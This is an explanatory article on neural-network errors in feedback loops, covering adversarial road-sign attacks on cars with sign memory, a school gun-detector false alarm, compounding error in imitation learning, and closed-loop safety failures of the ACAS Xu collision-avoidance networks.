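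Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed its position, however long that took. A typical tracker drops a missing object within three seconds. In the tests, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. The three cars still treated the sign as present. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. It makes sense for a speed limit, which applies only once the car has passed the sign.

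The researchers suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed so often. The results from the four cars give this only mixed support, because the one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that missed the altered stop signs had one. Many of the attacks may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that the cars' networks differ too much from the public detectors on which the researchers prepared the attacks.

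### Hiding a sign and faking one

Memory does, however, change how hard it is to fool a car, and it does so in opposite directions for the two kinds of error. Suppose that a car gets m looks at a sign as it approaches, each long enough for the system to detect the sign and store it. To hide a real sign, an attack must succeed at every look, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. To plant a false sign, an attack needs to succeed only once. If each look hides the real sign with probability h, or produces the false one with probability f, and the looks are independent, then

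chance that a real sign stays hidden = hᵐ

chance that the car stores a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With ten looks and a hiding rate of 70 per cent, the first formula gives 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. With a false-detection rate of 10 per cent, the second gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The false sign is over 20 times as likely to succeed, although its rate per look is one-seventh of the hiding rate.

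Wang and colleagues use a version of these formulas in which the rates vary with distance. In their example, an attack never works in one half of the car's approach and always works in the other, so its average success rate is 50 per cent, whether it aims to hide a sign or to fake one. But the hiding attack always fails overall, because the car stores the real sign in the half where hiding doesn't work. The faking attack always succeeds, because the car stores the false sign in the other half.

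The researchers then rescored the published attacks with memory included, using the detectors that the attackers had originally targeted. The average success rates of two hiding attacks fell from 56.8 and 47.5 per cent to 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, and the rate of the strongest fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. The paper that introduced the strongest hiding attack also described a way to fake a sign. The hiding attack had the higher success rate by the usual frame-by-frame average, but with memory included the fake sign scored much higher, at 87.6 per cent.

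In this model, the number of looks is d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the system can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. The rooftop tests took place at 5 mph for safety, which gives a car six times as many looks as it would get at 30 mph. For the cars with a memory, the attacks' low success rate in these tests may therefore understate the risk on ordinary roads.

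The false sign's advantage depends on the system storing a sign after a single detection. If the system instead had to detect a sign at four looks in a row, the chance of storing the false sign over ten looks would drop from 65 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, at the same detection rates. But the system would then miss the real sign, which goes undetected at 70 per cent of looks, on about 96 per cent of approaches instead of 3.

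### When the errors are not independent

Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if the looks are independent, but successive pictures of a stop sign share the same sunlight, lens and stickers. If whatever hides the sign at the first look also hides it at the other nine, the chance of missing it altogether is 70 per cent, not 3 per cent. The chance of a false sign also falls, from 65 per cent to 10 per cent, because ten identical looks are equivalent to one.

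Even a little dependence between looks removes much of the protection. Suppose that low sun hides the sign at every look on one approach in ten, and that on the other approaches the sign has an independent two-in-three chance of being hidden at each look. The sign is still hidden in 70 per cent of looks on average, but the chance of missing it completely rises from about 3 per cent to about 12 per cent.

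The effect is far larger for a good detector. If a detector misses the sign in 1 per cent of looks, independently each time, it would miss all ten looks only once in 10²⁰ approaches. But if glare hides the sign throughout one approach in a thousand, the detector would miss all ten looks in at least one approach in a thousand. Assuming independence would then understate the miss rate by a factor of at least 10¹⁷, and a test on separate photographs would not reveal the error.

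The rooftop results look more like the dependent case. Each of the 30 combinations either failed all three tries or succeeded in all three. If each try had depended on independent looks with middling success rates, some mixed results would be likely, although three tries per combination are too few to be sure.

Dependence between misses also matters in the simulated drives, where the researchers deleted the sign from each frame at random, at the rate they had measured for that distance, regardless of whether it had been deleted from the frame before. In the YOLO v3 example, the detector missed the sign in 9.6 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in six particular frames in a row is less than one in a million, and a tracker with Apollo's settings would almost never delete the track. But real misses may well come in bursts,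 as when a shadow crosses the sign, and the simulation would then have made the car look safer than it was. A second kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, helps to the extent that its errors have different causes.

### A false alarm at a school

A single false detection can also lead to a wrong action when a system only gives advice, even if people review that advice. On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn detained four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun detector flagged one of them, a 16-year-old who had been eating a packet of crisps.

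The detector, from Omnilert, searches pictures from the school system's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. The detector does not contact the police itself or lock any doors.

Accounts differ on what triggered the alert. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the packet's colours and the way the student held the packet made it look like a gun. The state's Inspector General for Education later concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered the alert, the Banner reported. A fragile network's output can depend on irrelevant details such as lighting and grip. But nobody has published a test of whether a slightly different grip would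 have prevented the alert, so the case is better evidence of what can follow a false output than of fragility.

Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the picture first, thought it showed something that closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. to 15 people at once, five from the school system and ten from the police. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police sergeant had reviewed and cancelled it, correcting the mistake that the software had made and Omnilert's staff had repeated.

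At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The principal told the inspector general's investigators that she had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture. She said she noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds. The cancellation had come as a separate text, which was easy to miss while zooming in on a phone.

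The students dispute this account and sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, they allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

On either account, the software's error reached the police through a person who acted on an alert that others had already cancelled. As the formula for false signs implies, when any one of 15 recipients can set off a response, a correct decision by the official reviewers is not enough to prevent one. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends its alerts only to the security team. Its head of school security told the Banner that limiting recipients can prevent such misunderstandings. The inspector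 general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

### Thresholds and unequal costs

Omnilert defends sending doubtful pictures for review on the grounds that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", as its statement to WMAR-2 News puts it. This is an argument for a low threshold, and one can make it exact. Let p be the probability that an object is a gun, M the cost of missing a gun and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs pM on average, and raising an alert costs (1 − p)F. An alert is the cheaper choice when

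p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a probability of 0.001. The system should then raise an alert even if the chance that an object is a gun is only slightly above one in a thousand.

Because guns in schools are rare, a low threshold produces mostly false alarms even when the detector is good. Suppose cameras record a million scenes, ten of which contain a visible gun. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other scenes raises nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose a lower threshold would catch the tenth gun but raise the number of false alarms to 5,000. Lowering it is worthwhile only if missing one gun does more harm than 4,000 false alarms.

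Baltimore County's record fits this pattern. The system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and The Baltimore Banner reported that fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police. The students' lawyer said there were 12 false alarms a day. Across the 7,000 cameras the school system describes, that is one false alarm per camera about every 19 months. A camera with that record would look excellent in a test of a few weeks, even though thousands of them produce false alarms every day.

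The p in the formula must be a real probability, and a network's score often isn't one. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the lawsuit states that the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent. This doesn't establish a nine in ten chance of a gun unless someone has checked that about nine in ten alerts with that rating were right. Such a high success rate seems unlikely, because so few alerts of any kind need the police.

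The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. If a false alarm takes a trained reviewer a minute to check, F is small and a low threshold makes sense. If it sends armed officers to a group of teenagers, F includes the chance that someone gets shot, and the threshold should be much higher. A school can set a low threshold for the software and a high one for the people who decide whether to call the police. At Kenwood, the alert did not meet the higher threshold but reached the police anyway.

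The same reasoning applies to a car that may have detected a stop sign. Braking for a false sign delays the car by a few seconds on an empty road, but can cause a rear-end collision on a busy one. Failing to brake for a real sign may be harmless at a deserted junction and fatal at a crowded one. A threshold that suits one road can therefore be wrong for another, even if the detector is equally accurate on both.

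Lowering a threshold helps only when the input contains some trace of the object. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same Omnilert product did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Tennessee in January 2025. A survivor has since sued the company. If a gun stays under clothing, no camera can see it, and a lower threshold would only add false alarms.

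## How small errors grow in a feedback loop

*Compounding error* is the growth of small mistakes over successive steps as each one moves the system into less familiar states. When a neural network steers a car, each command changes the next camera image. A mistake may leave the car in a position that appears in few training images, which makes another mistake more likely. By contrast, misreading a stop sign in one frame doesn't make the next frame harder to read, because the sign stays where it is whatever the detector reports.

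### A loop with one number

Let x(k) be a car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane at step k, and let u(k) be the steering correction. Suppose that

x(k+1) = 1.05 x(k) + u(k)

Without correction, the deviation grows by 5 per cent at each step, so a deviation of 0.1 metres becomes about 13 metres after 100 steps. Suppose a network has learned to steer back in proportion to the deviation x, with u = −0.25x. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.05 − 0.25 = 0.80, and after ten steps about a tenth of it is left.

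This loop also limits the effect of a persistent fault. If a badly mounted camera adds 0.1 to every command, the car's offset x settles where x = 0.80x + 0.1, which is at 0.5 metres. This is five times the error in each command.

The same network may respond more weakly in a region where it had little training data. If its correction there is only −0.03x, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.02, so 0.1 metres grows to about 0.72 metres in 100 steps. The camera fault no longer leads to a fixed offset, and by itself would push the car about 31 metres off course in the same time.

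The weak response is hard to notice in an open-loop test on recorded images. At a deviation of 0.1 metres, the good network's command is −0.025 and the weak one's is −0.003, so a test that tolerates errors of 0.03 would pass both. The weak network would even look very robust, because its output barely changes when its input does. A low Lipschitz constant helps keep a classifier's label from changing when its input changes slightly, but this loop needs a response of at least 0.05 per metre to stay stable. A response above 2.05 per metre is also dangerous, because each correction overshoots by more than the original deviation and the car swings from side to side, farther each time.

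Stability is therefore a property of the network and the car together. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out that control engineers define stability for systems that change over time, while recent AI research has mostly used the word to mean resistance to shifts in a dataset. They argue that the second meaning is not enough for systems that act.

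### Learning to drive by watching

Engineers often train a controller by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the network to output the expert's action in each recorded situation. A good driver rarely strays far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. This is one way a network can end up with a response of −0.03 where it needs −0.25.

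Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let e be the chance that the network's action differs from the expert's in a situation the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the network would make eT of them on average. In a loop, however, a single mistake can take the machine somewhere the expert never went, and the network may then be wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t can therefore spoil T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this by e and adding it up over all the steps gives about eT²/2. The published bound is slightly looser:

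extra cost ≤ eT²

where each step costs at most 1. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to 10, against 0.1 if errors did not compound.

The bound is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous answer. The example's formula describes a program in which each slip makes the later answers wrong until another slip makes them right again. With the same e and T, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

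More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that steered a car in a racing game using a weighted sum of pixel values, not a neural network. The program predicted the human player's steering well, even on recordings it was not trained on. It still drove off the road three or four times a lap, however many laps the player recorded. The recorded laps were nearly all alike, and the program did not learn from them how to recover.

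### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The engineers train a policy on the expert's recordings, then let that policy drive. The expert records the right action for every situation the policy gets into, but the car doesn't carry it out. The engineers add these answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it and repeat the process. If a policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the next one has examples of how to steer back from there.

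The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that a wrong action costs at most r in total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With enough rounds of training, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than

r e T + a constant

where e is now the error that the best single policy could achieve on the situations the learners actually got into. The cost grows in proportion to T and no longer to T². If r is 5, then the first term is 0.5 in the example above.

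The guarantee is weaker when mistakes are harder to recover from. If a single mistake sends a car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, so r can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The learner may also be unable to fit the enlarged collection of examples, which would make e large.

In Ross and colleagues' experiments, DAgger did much better than plain imitation. In a racing game set on a track floating in space, its policy almost never fell off after five rounds of training, each using one lap (about 1,000 examples), and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so it never demonstrated what to do when standing right next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck there too, but the expert then supplied the correct actions and they learned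 to get out.

A fall in a video game harms no one, but on a real road, DAgger would require an unfinished policy to steer while a person labelled its mistakes. That risk is a good reason to look for methods that need only the expert's recordings.

### When actions are continuous

The bound eT² depends on counting actions as right or wrong. This works for a choice between "left" and "right", but a steering angle of 3.01 degrees counts as a mismatch with 3 degrees even though it is practically as good. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come very close to an expert's smooth response without ever matching it exactly, which makes e equal to 1 and the bound useless.

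They therefore measure the size of the errors and find that the errors can grow exponentially even in a very favourable setting. In this setting, the expert's actions are smooth and never random. The machine is stable both when the expert controls it and when nobody does, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. The learner does not know how the machine responds to commands and can study only the expert's demonstrations.

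The result concerns policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. Such a policy responds smoothly to the current state, has no memory of earlier states, and uses the same amount and kind of randomness everywhere, if it uses any. For some machine and expert within a carefully constructed family, every method that produces a simple policy has an error in operation of at least

C × min(1.05ᵀ ε, 1/(ML²))

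Here ε is an error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states, L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy is, and C is a constant. The 1.05 is unrelated to the 1.05 in the car example. 1.05ᵀ is about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The second term caps the growth, and the cap is lower for steeper and more curved policies.

The proof depends only on the policy the method produces, so it holds regardless of how the method uses the demonstrations. But the result concerns the hardest case in the family, and it does not show that errors grow at this rate in an ordinary robot.

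### Two machines that look the same

The proof relies on two machines that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has a state made of two numbers, x and y. With one particular choice of the construction's free parameter, the machines behave as follows when nobody controls them:

| Machine | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4x + 0.6y | −0.6x + 0.2y |
| B | −0.9x + 0.6y | 0.2y |

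Both machines settle at zero if nothing disturbs them. In machine A, x would grow by 40 per cent a step on its own, but it also pushes y in the opposite direction, and y then pulls x back.

The experts for both machines add −0.6y to x, which cancels the effect of y. In the relevant demonstrations, x starts at zero and the experts keep it there. The recordings are therefore the same for both machines and don't show how an expert would respond if x were not zero.

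A learner that copies the −0.6y removes the pull that kept machine A stable. It must also choose a response to x, say ax. Each step on machine A then multiplies x by 1.4 + a, so the machine is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4. On machine B the factor is −0.9 + a, so a must be between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a stabilizes both machines. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives factors of 1.15 on A and −1.15 on B, so after 50 steps a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1.

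Something must first move x away from zero. In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve that nobody can learn perfectly from a finite number of examples. The learner's small error there moves x slightly off zero, and the feedback loop then amplifies that deviation.

Sending no commands would keep both machines stable, though it would not imitate the expert. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, the network's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in operation rose. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random commands eventually did better than all the learned policies.

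### Machines that are unstable on their own

Some machines, like the car in the first example, are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some of these machines, any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations has an error of at least C × min(2ᵀε, 1) over T steps. The factor 2ᵀ passes a million after 20 steps. This bound applies to all policies, not just simple ones, including those that use memory, make sudden jumps between actions or use randomness cleverly.

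This theorem needs a state with many dimensions. For a task of 100 steps, the proof requires at least 43. When the state is a single number, some policies can stop the error from growing, and they also show why the restriction to simple policies matters in stable machines. Suppose that the deviation x(k+1) is either 1.05x(k) + u(k) or −1.05x(k) + u(k), where u(k) is the command, and the learner does not know which. With any fixed response u(k) = ax(k), the deviation grows by at least 5% per step in one of the two cases. But a policy with a memory can compare its last command with the result, work out the sign, and cancel the deviation at the next step. A policy that alternates between −1.05x(k) and +1.05x(k) also succeeds, because at worst a deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.21 in size before the next command brings it to zero.

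A policy can also choose between these two commands by tossing a coin at every step. Each toss is equally likely to bring x to zero or multiply it by 2.1. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has a deviation, but that deviation is about 1,700 times its original size. For a robot near people, such a policy would replace frequent small errors with rare, very large ones that a short test would probably miss.

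### Diffusion policies and action chunking

Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that some popular methods in robotics work partly because they produce policies that are not simple. One is the *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several rounds. Its randomness can differ from state to state. In simulations of their difficult stable machine, a diffusion policy built up less error than plain behaviour cloning. They call this evidence preliminary, and also prove a weaker lower bound that covers many such random policies.

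*Action chunking* reduced the error further. With this method, the policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries out all or part of the sequence before the policy receives the state again. In the simulations, the error did not grow exponentially with chunks of four or eight actions.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out the usual argument for chunking, which is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. With chunks of ten actions, a 100-step task needs only ten decisions. But each wrong decision spoils ten steps, and a decision that contains ten actions has more ways to be wrong. If each decision is ten times as likely to be wrong, the worst-case bound is still 10.

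*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument. If the robot is stable on its own, a deviation shrinks while the robot carries out a chunk, because the policy is not reacting to it. Suppose the deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step, and a bad reaction by the policy can multiply it by up to five. After eight steps, only 17 per cent of the deviation remains, so even a fivefold increase would leave it smaller than it was at the start. If a bad reaction could multiply it by ten, 11 steps would be enough.

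Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that once the chunks of actions are long enough, the policy's error in operation is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine and the policy. The robot has to carry out the whole chunk, because if it predicts eight actions and uses only the first, the feedback is unchanged.

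Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it depends on the machine being stable on its own. Many robot arms are close to stable, since the network sends a target position and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. The car in the first example is unstable, so its deviation would grow by 5 per cent at every step of a chunk planned without feedback, and longer chunks would make the deviation larger.

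Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by slightly changing one action and measuring whether the resulting deviation grew. In most states, the deviation's growth or shrinkage was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, deviations grew more often than they shrank, both in states from the demonstrations and in states that the policies reached themselves. The growth was often modest. On one task, which involves fitting a square part, the median rate would enlarge a deviation by about half over 24 steps. Letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

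If stability is this rare, it can hardly be the only reason chunking works. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that chunking does reduce compounding error, but that policies which choose one action at a time from an old observation often perform just as well. They attribute much of the remaining benefit to a chunked policy learning to predict an action from observations of many different ages, which has an effect similar to averaging several networks.

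### Demonstrations that include recovery

Changing the data can help even when the machine is unstable on its own. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert keeps the machine stable and the demonstrations are *well spread*, which roughly means they cover the area around the expert's usual path smoothly and without gaps. In the two-machine example, a few demonstrations with x away from zero would have shown which of the two machines it was.

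An expert's best performances usually lack this spread. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands as the machine carries them out. The recordings must contain the expert's intended commands, without the disturbances, so that the network learns to correct errors rather than copy the noise. Some demonstrations should have no disturbances, because disturbances can shift the machine's average path away from the one the network should follow.

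Unlike DAgger, this method collects all the data before training and never puts an unfinished policy in control. However, it disturbs a real machine while the expert is using it. The theory also applies only near the expert's path, so the method offers no protection if a gust of wind carries a drone much further from that path than any of the disturbances did.

### What a network changes by being switched on

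A network can also disturb a loop that already has a working controller. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) studies networks that add a correction to a conventional controller's commands, and distinguishes three kinds of error.

The *closed-loop identification error* arises before the network controls anything. Engineers usually need a controller to stabilize an unstable machine while they collect data from it. That controller reacts to random disturbances, so its commands are correlated with them in the data. The network may then learn the effects of past noise as if they were part of how the machine works.

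The *action error* arises when a network with fixed weights controls a machine. The network's commands move the machine into different states from those in the training data, and the weights that suited the old states may not suit the new ones. If the network keeps learning during operation, the best weights keep changing as the machine moves. The *tracking error* is the gap between the current weights and the best ones.

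Lippi gives a formula for the shift that fixed weights cause:

Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λ θ̃

Here θ̃ is the error in the weights, Λ converts it into an error in the machine's next state, and Φ is the matrix that carries a deviation to the next step. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. When the state is a single number, the formula reduces to the calculation from the car example. If Φ is 0.80 and the wrong weights add 0.1 at each step, the shift is 0.1/(1 − 0.80) = 0.5. Near the machine's resting point, the cost is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift reduces the cost to a quarter.

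The formula holds only if the loop is stable and the shift is small enough for Φ to stay roughly constant. Lippi's simulation shows what can happen outside those limits. It models one joint of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that supports a person's limbs, as

x(k+1) = 1.05 x(k) + 0.15 x(k)³ + u(k) + noise

where x is the joint's angle in radians. A small network learned from 150 samples in which the joint was meant to swing by only 0.3 radians each way. At that angle, the cubic term adds just 0.004, which is easily lost in the noise. Lippi then froze the network's weights and gave the joint a much larger movement to follow. At 1 radian the cubic term is 0.15, about 37 times as large.

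With frozen weights, the joint's movement diverged in 64 of 100 runs. For the 36 stable runs, Lippi reports the average squared distance between the joint's actual and intended positions:

| Controller | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With the frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With a network that kept learning | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learned too slowly | 0.7096 |
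| With a network that learned too fast, without limits on its updates | 19.3110 |

These averages leave out the 64 runs in which the frozen network failed. Without those runs, it looks like an improvement on the conventional controller. Continued learning worked far better at a suitable speed, but at the wrong speed it was worse than no network.

Lippi also tried a method that removes the identification error from the training data. After Lippi froze the resulting model, the size of the joint's swing was still wrong by 48 per cent. Clean training data did not prevent the second error, which supports the distinction between the two. A classical adaptive controller, which adjusts a few constants in a fixed equation, had a squared error of 0.0062, close to that of the learning network.

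The 64 per cent failure rate is weak evidence of how often real exoskeletons would fail. The simulated joint can turn 5 radians (about 286 degrees) in each direction, which no human knee can do. The simulation also leaves out neighbouring joints that pull on the joint, a wearer who pushes back and sudden contact with the ground. Lippi expects coupling between joints to amplify the effects of wrong weights, and leaves hardware tests to future work.

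The experiment also doesn't separate two possible causes of the failure. The network's own commands changed the states it encountered, but so did the larger movement that Lippi asked for. A network trained only on small swings might have failed at large ones even if its outputs had no effect on its inputs. A run with the original small movement and the network switched on would help separate the two causes.

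## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network checked alone and in flight

Researchers have studied in detail how open-loop and closed-loop tests differ, using an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The prototype's networks are small enough that researchers can mathematically prove properties of both the networks alone and the aircraft they steer.

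### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is based on a large table of scores. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, the direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination, the table scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). Once a second, the system picks the advisory with the best score.

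The table covers 120 million combinations. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained 45 networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space. There is one network for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the remaining five numbers as its input.

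In many states, the best advisory scores only slightly better than the runner-up. When Julian and colleagues trained a single large network to minimise the ordinary squared error, it reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. When they penalised the network more heavily for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, the figure rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

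### Proofs about a network on its own

*Formal verification* means proving that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in some range, not only those someone has tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for the 45 networks in open loop. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged but replaces a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of which neurons output zero, the network is a weighted sum plus a constant, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. But 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so the Reluplex program splits the problem into cases only where it has to.

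One requirement is that "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It applies when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart, the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more. Katz and colleagues needed just under eight hours of computing to prove that all 42 networks covered by the requirement meet it. Verification programs have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu tasks, some of which originally took days.

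However, the proof does not show that the aircraft stay apart. At these speeds they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a *near mid-air collision*, in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 12 feet sideways in that time, so no output from the network can prevent the near collision. The requirement is still a sensible check, because "clear of conflict" would be an absurd answer here. But safety depends on the advisories during the preceding minute and on how the aircraft moves in response. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with one that could verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

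Reluplex can also prove robustness around a single input. At one test point, no change of up to 0.025 in the network's inputs altered the advisory, but some change of up to 0.05 did. This result, too, applies to only one second of a flight.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks keep aircraft apart in closed loop. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Any collision under these conditions would result from the system's advice or its limited range, not from sensor noise or a slow pilot.

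Their method starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings. Each cell also specifies the last advisory and whether the aircraft are level or approaching each other vertically. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, run the aircraft's motion backwards by one second under that last advisory. This gives every earlier state from which the advisory would lead into the cell.
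3. Round the earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the points where a network really does give that advisory. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no flight can end in that cell. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, they are outside the system's range, and the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.
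5. Replay the start of that path with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft now stay apart, make the grid finer and search again.

Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the method only has to run the networks, not analyze their neurons. But a proof of safety applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, because the original network may give a different advisory between two grid points. Engineers could build the rounding into the aircraft so that the proof covers the aircraft's system, under the same assumptions about sensors and flight.

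### The collisions

The attempt to prove safety failed. The search usually took less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision that also happened with the original networks.

In one case the system's advice created the danger. The ownship was flying at 114 feet per second (78 mph), and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. By the paper's equations of motion, the two aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the ownship had kept flying straight. But the networks began to advise a right turn when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away. The ownship turned back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later they were about 250 feet apart.

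In another case the networks advised a weak right turn almost as soon as the intruder came into range, and the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. But the same equations show that a strong right turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft roughly 4,000 feet apart, so there was enough time to avoid the close approach, and the networks advised the wrong turn.

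The clearest example of fragility involved more ordinary speeds, 111 feet per second for the ownship and 390 feet per second (266 mph) for the intruder. The networks take the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, and both ends of that range mean "directly behind". As the intruder crossed this line, its true direction changed by 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumped from −179.29 to 179.39. In the same second, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. The aircraft came within 471 feet of each other 16 seconds later. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the gap would have been about 700 feet.

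Bak and Tran say the jump in the angle is the likely cause. The timing supports this, as does the fact that the earlier turn would have worked. A stronger test would be to retrain the network on the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump, and see whether it still switches to a right turn.

### A proof that succeeded

Many of the failures combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. This time the proof succeeded for the rounded system, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. These speeds are about 680 to 820 mph, faster than airliners cruise, so the guarantee is of little use to most uncrewed aircraft.

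For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe. A finer grid led to the discovery of a near collision at 964.1 feet per second in the system using the original networks. The aircraft started at different altitudes, and when they lost their vertical separation they were 498.5 feet apart horizontally. That is 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit, so a slightly narrower definition of a near collision would have excluded this case.

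### Why random simulation misses rare failures

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations for comparison, drawing directions and speeds evenly from the whole operating range. In 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, they found an average of 17.07 unsafe paths per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. These are not accident rates, because real traffic does not spread evenly over all possible speeds and directions.

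If a failure has probability p in each encounter, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

With an average of 0.07 failures per batch, the chance of seeing no failures in a batch is 93 per cent. An engineer who ran a single batch of 1.5 million encounters at different altitudes would therefore probably see none and might conclude that the system was safe.

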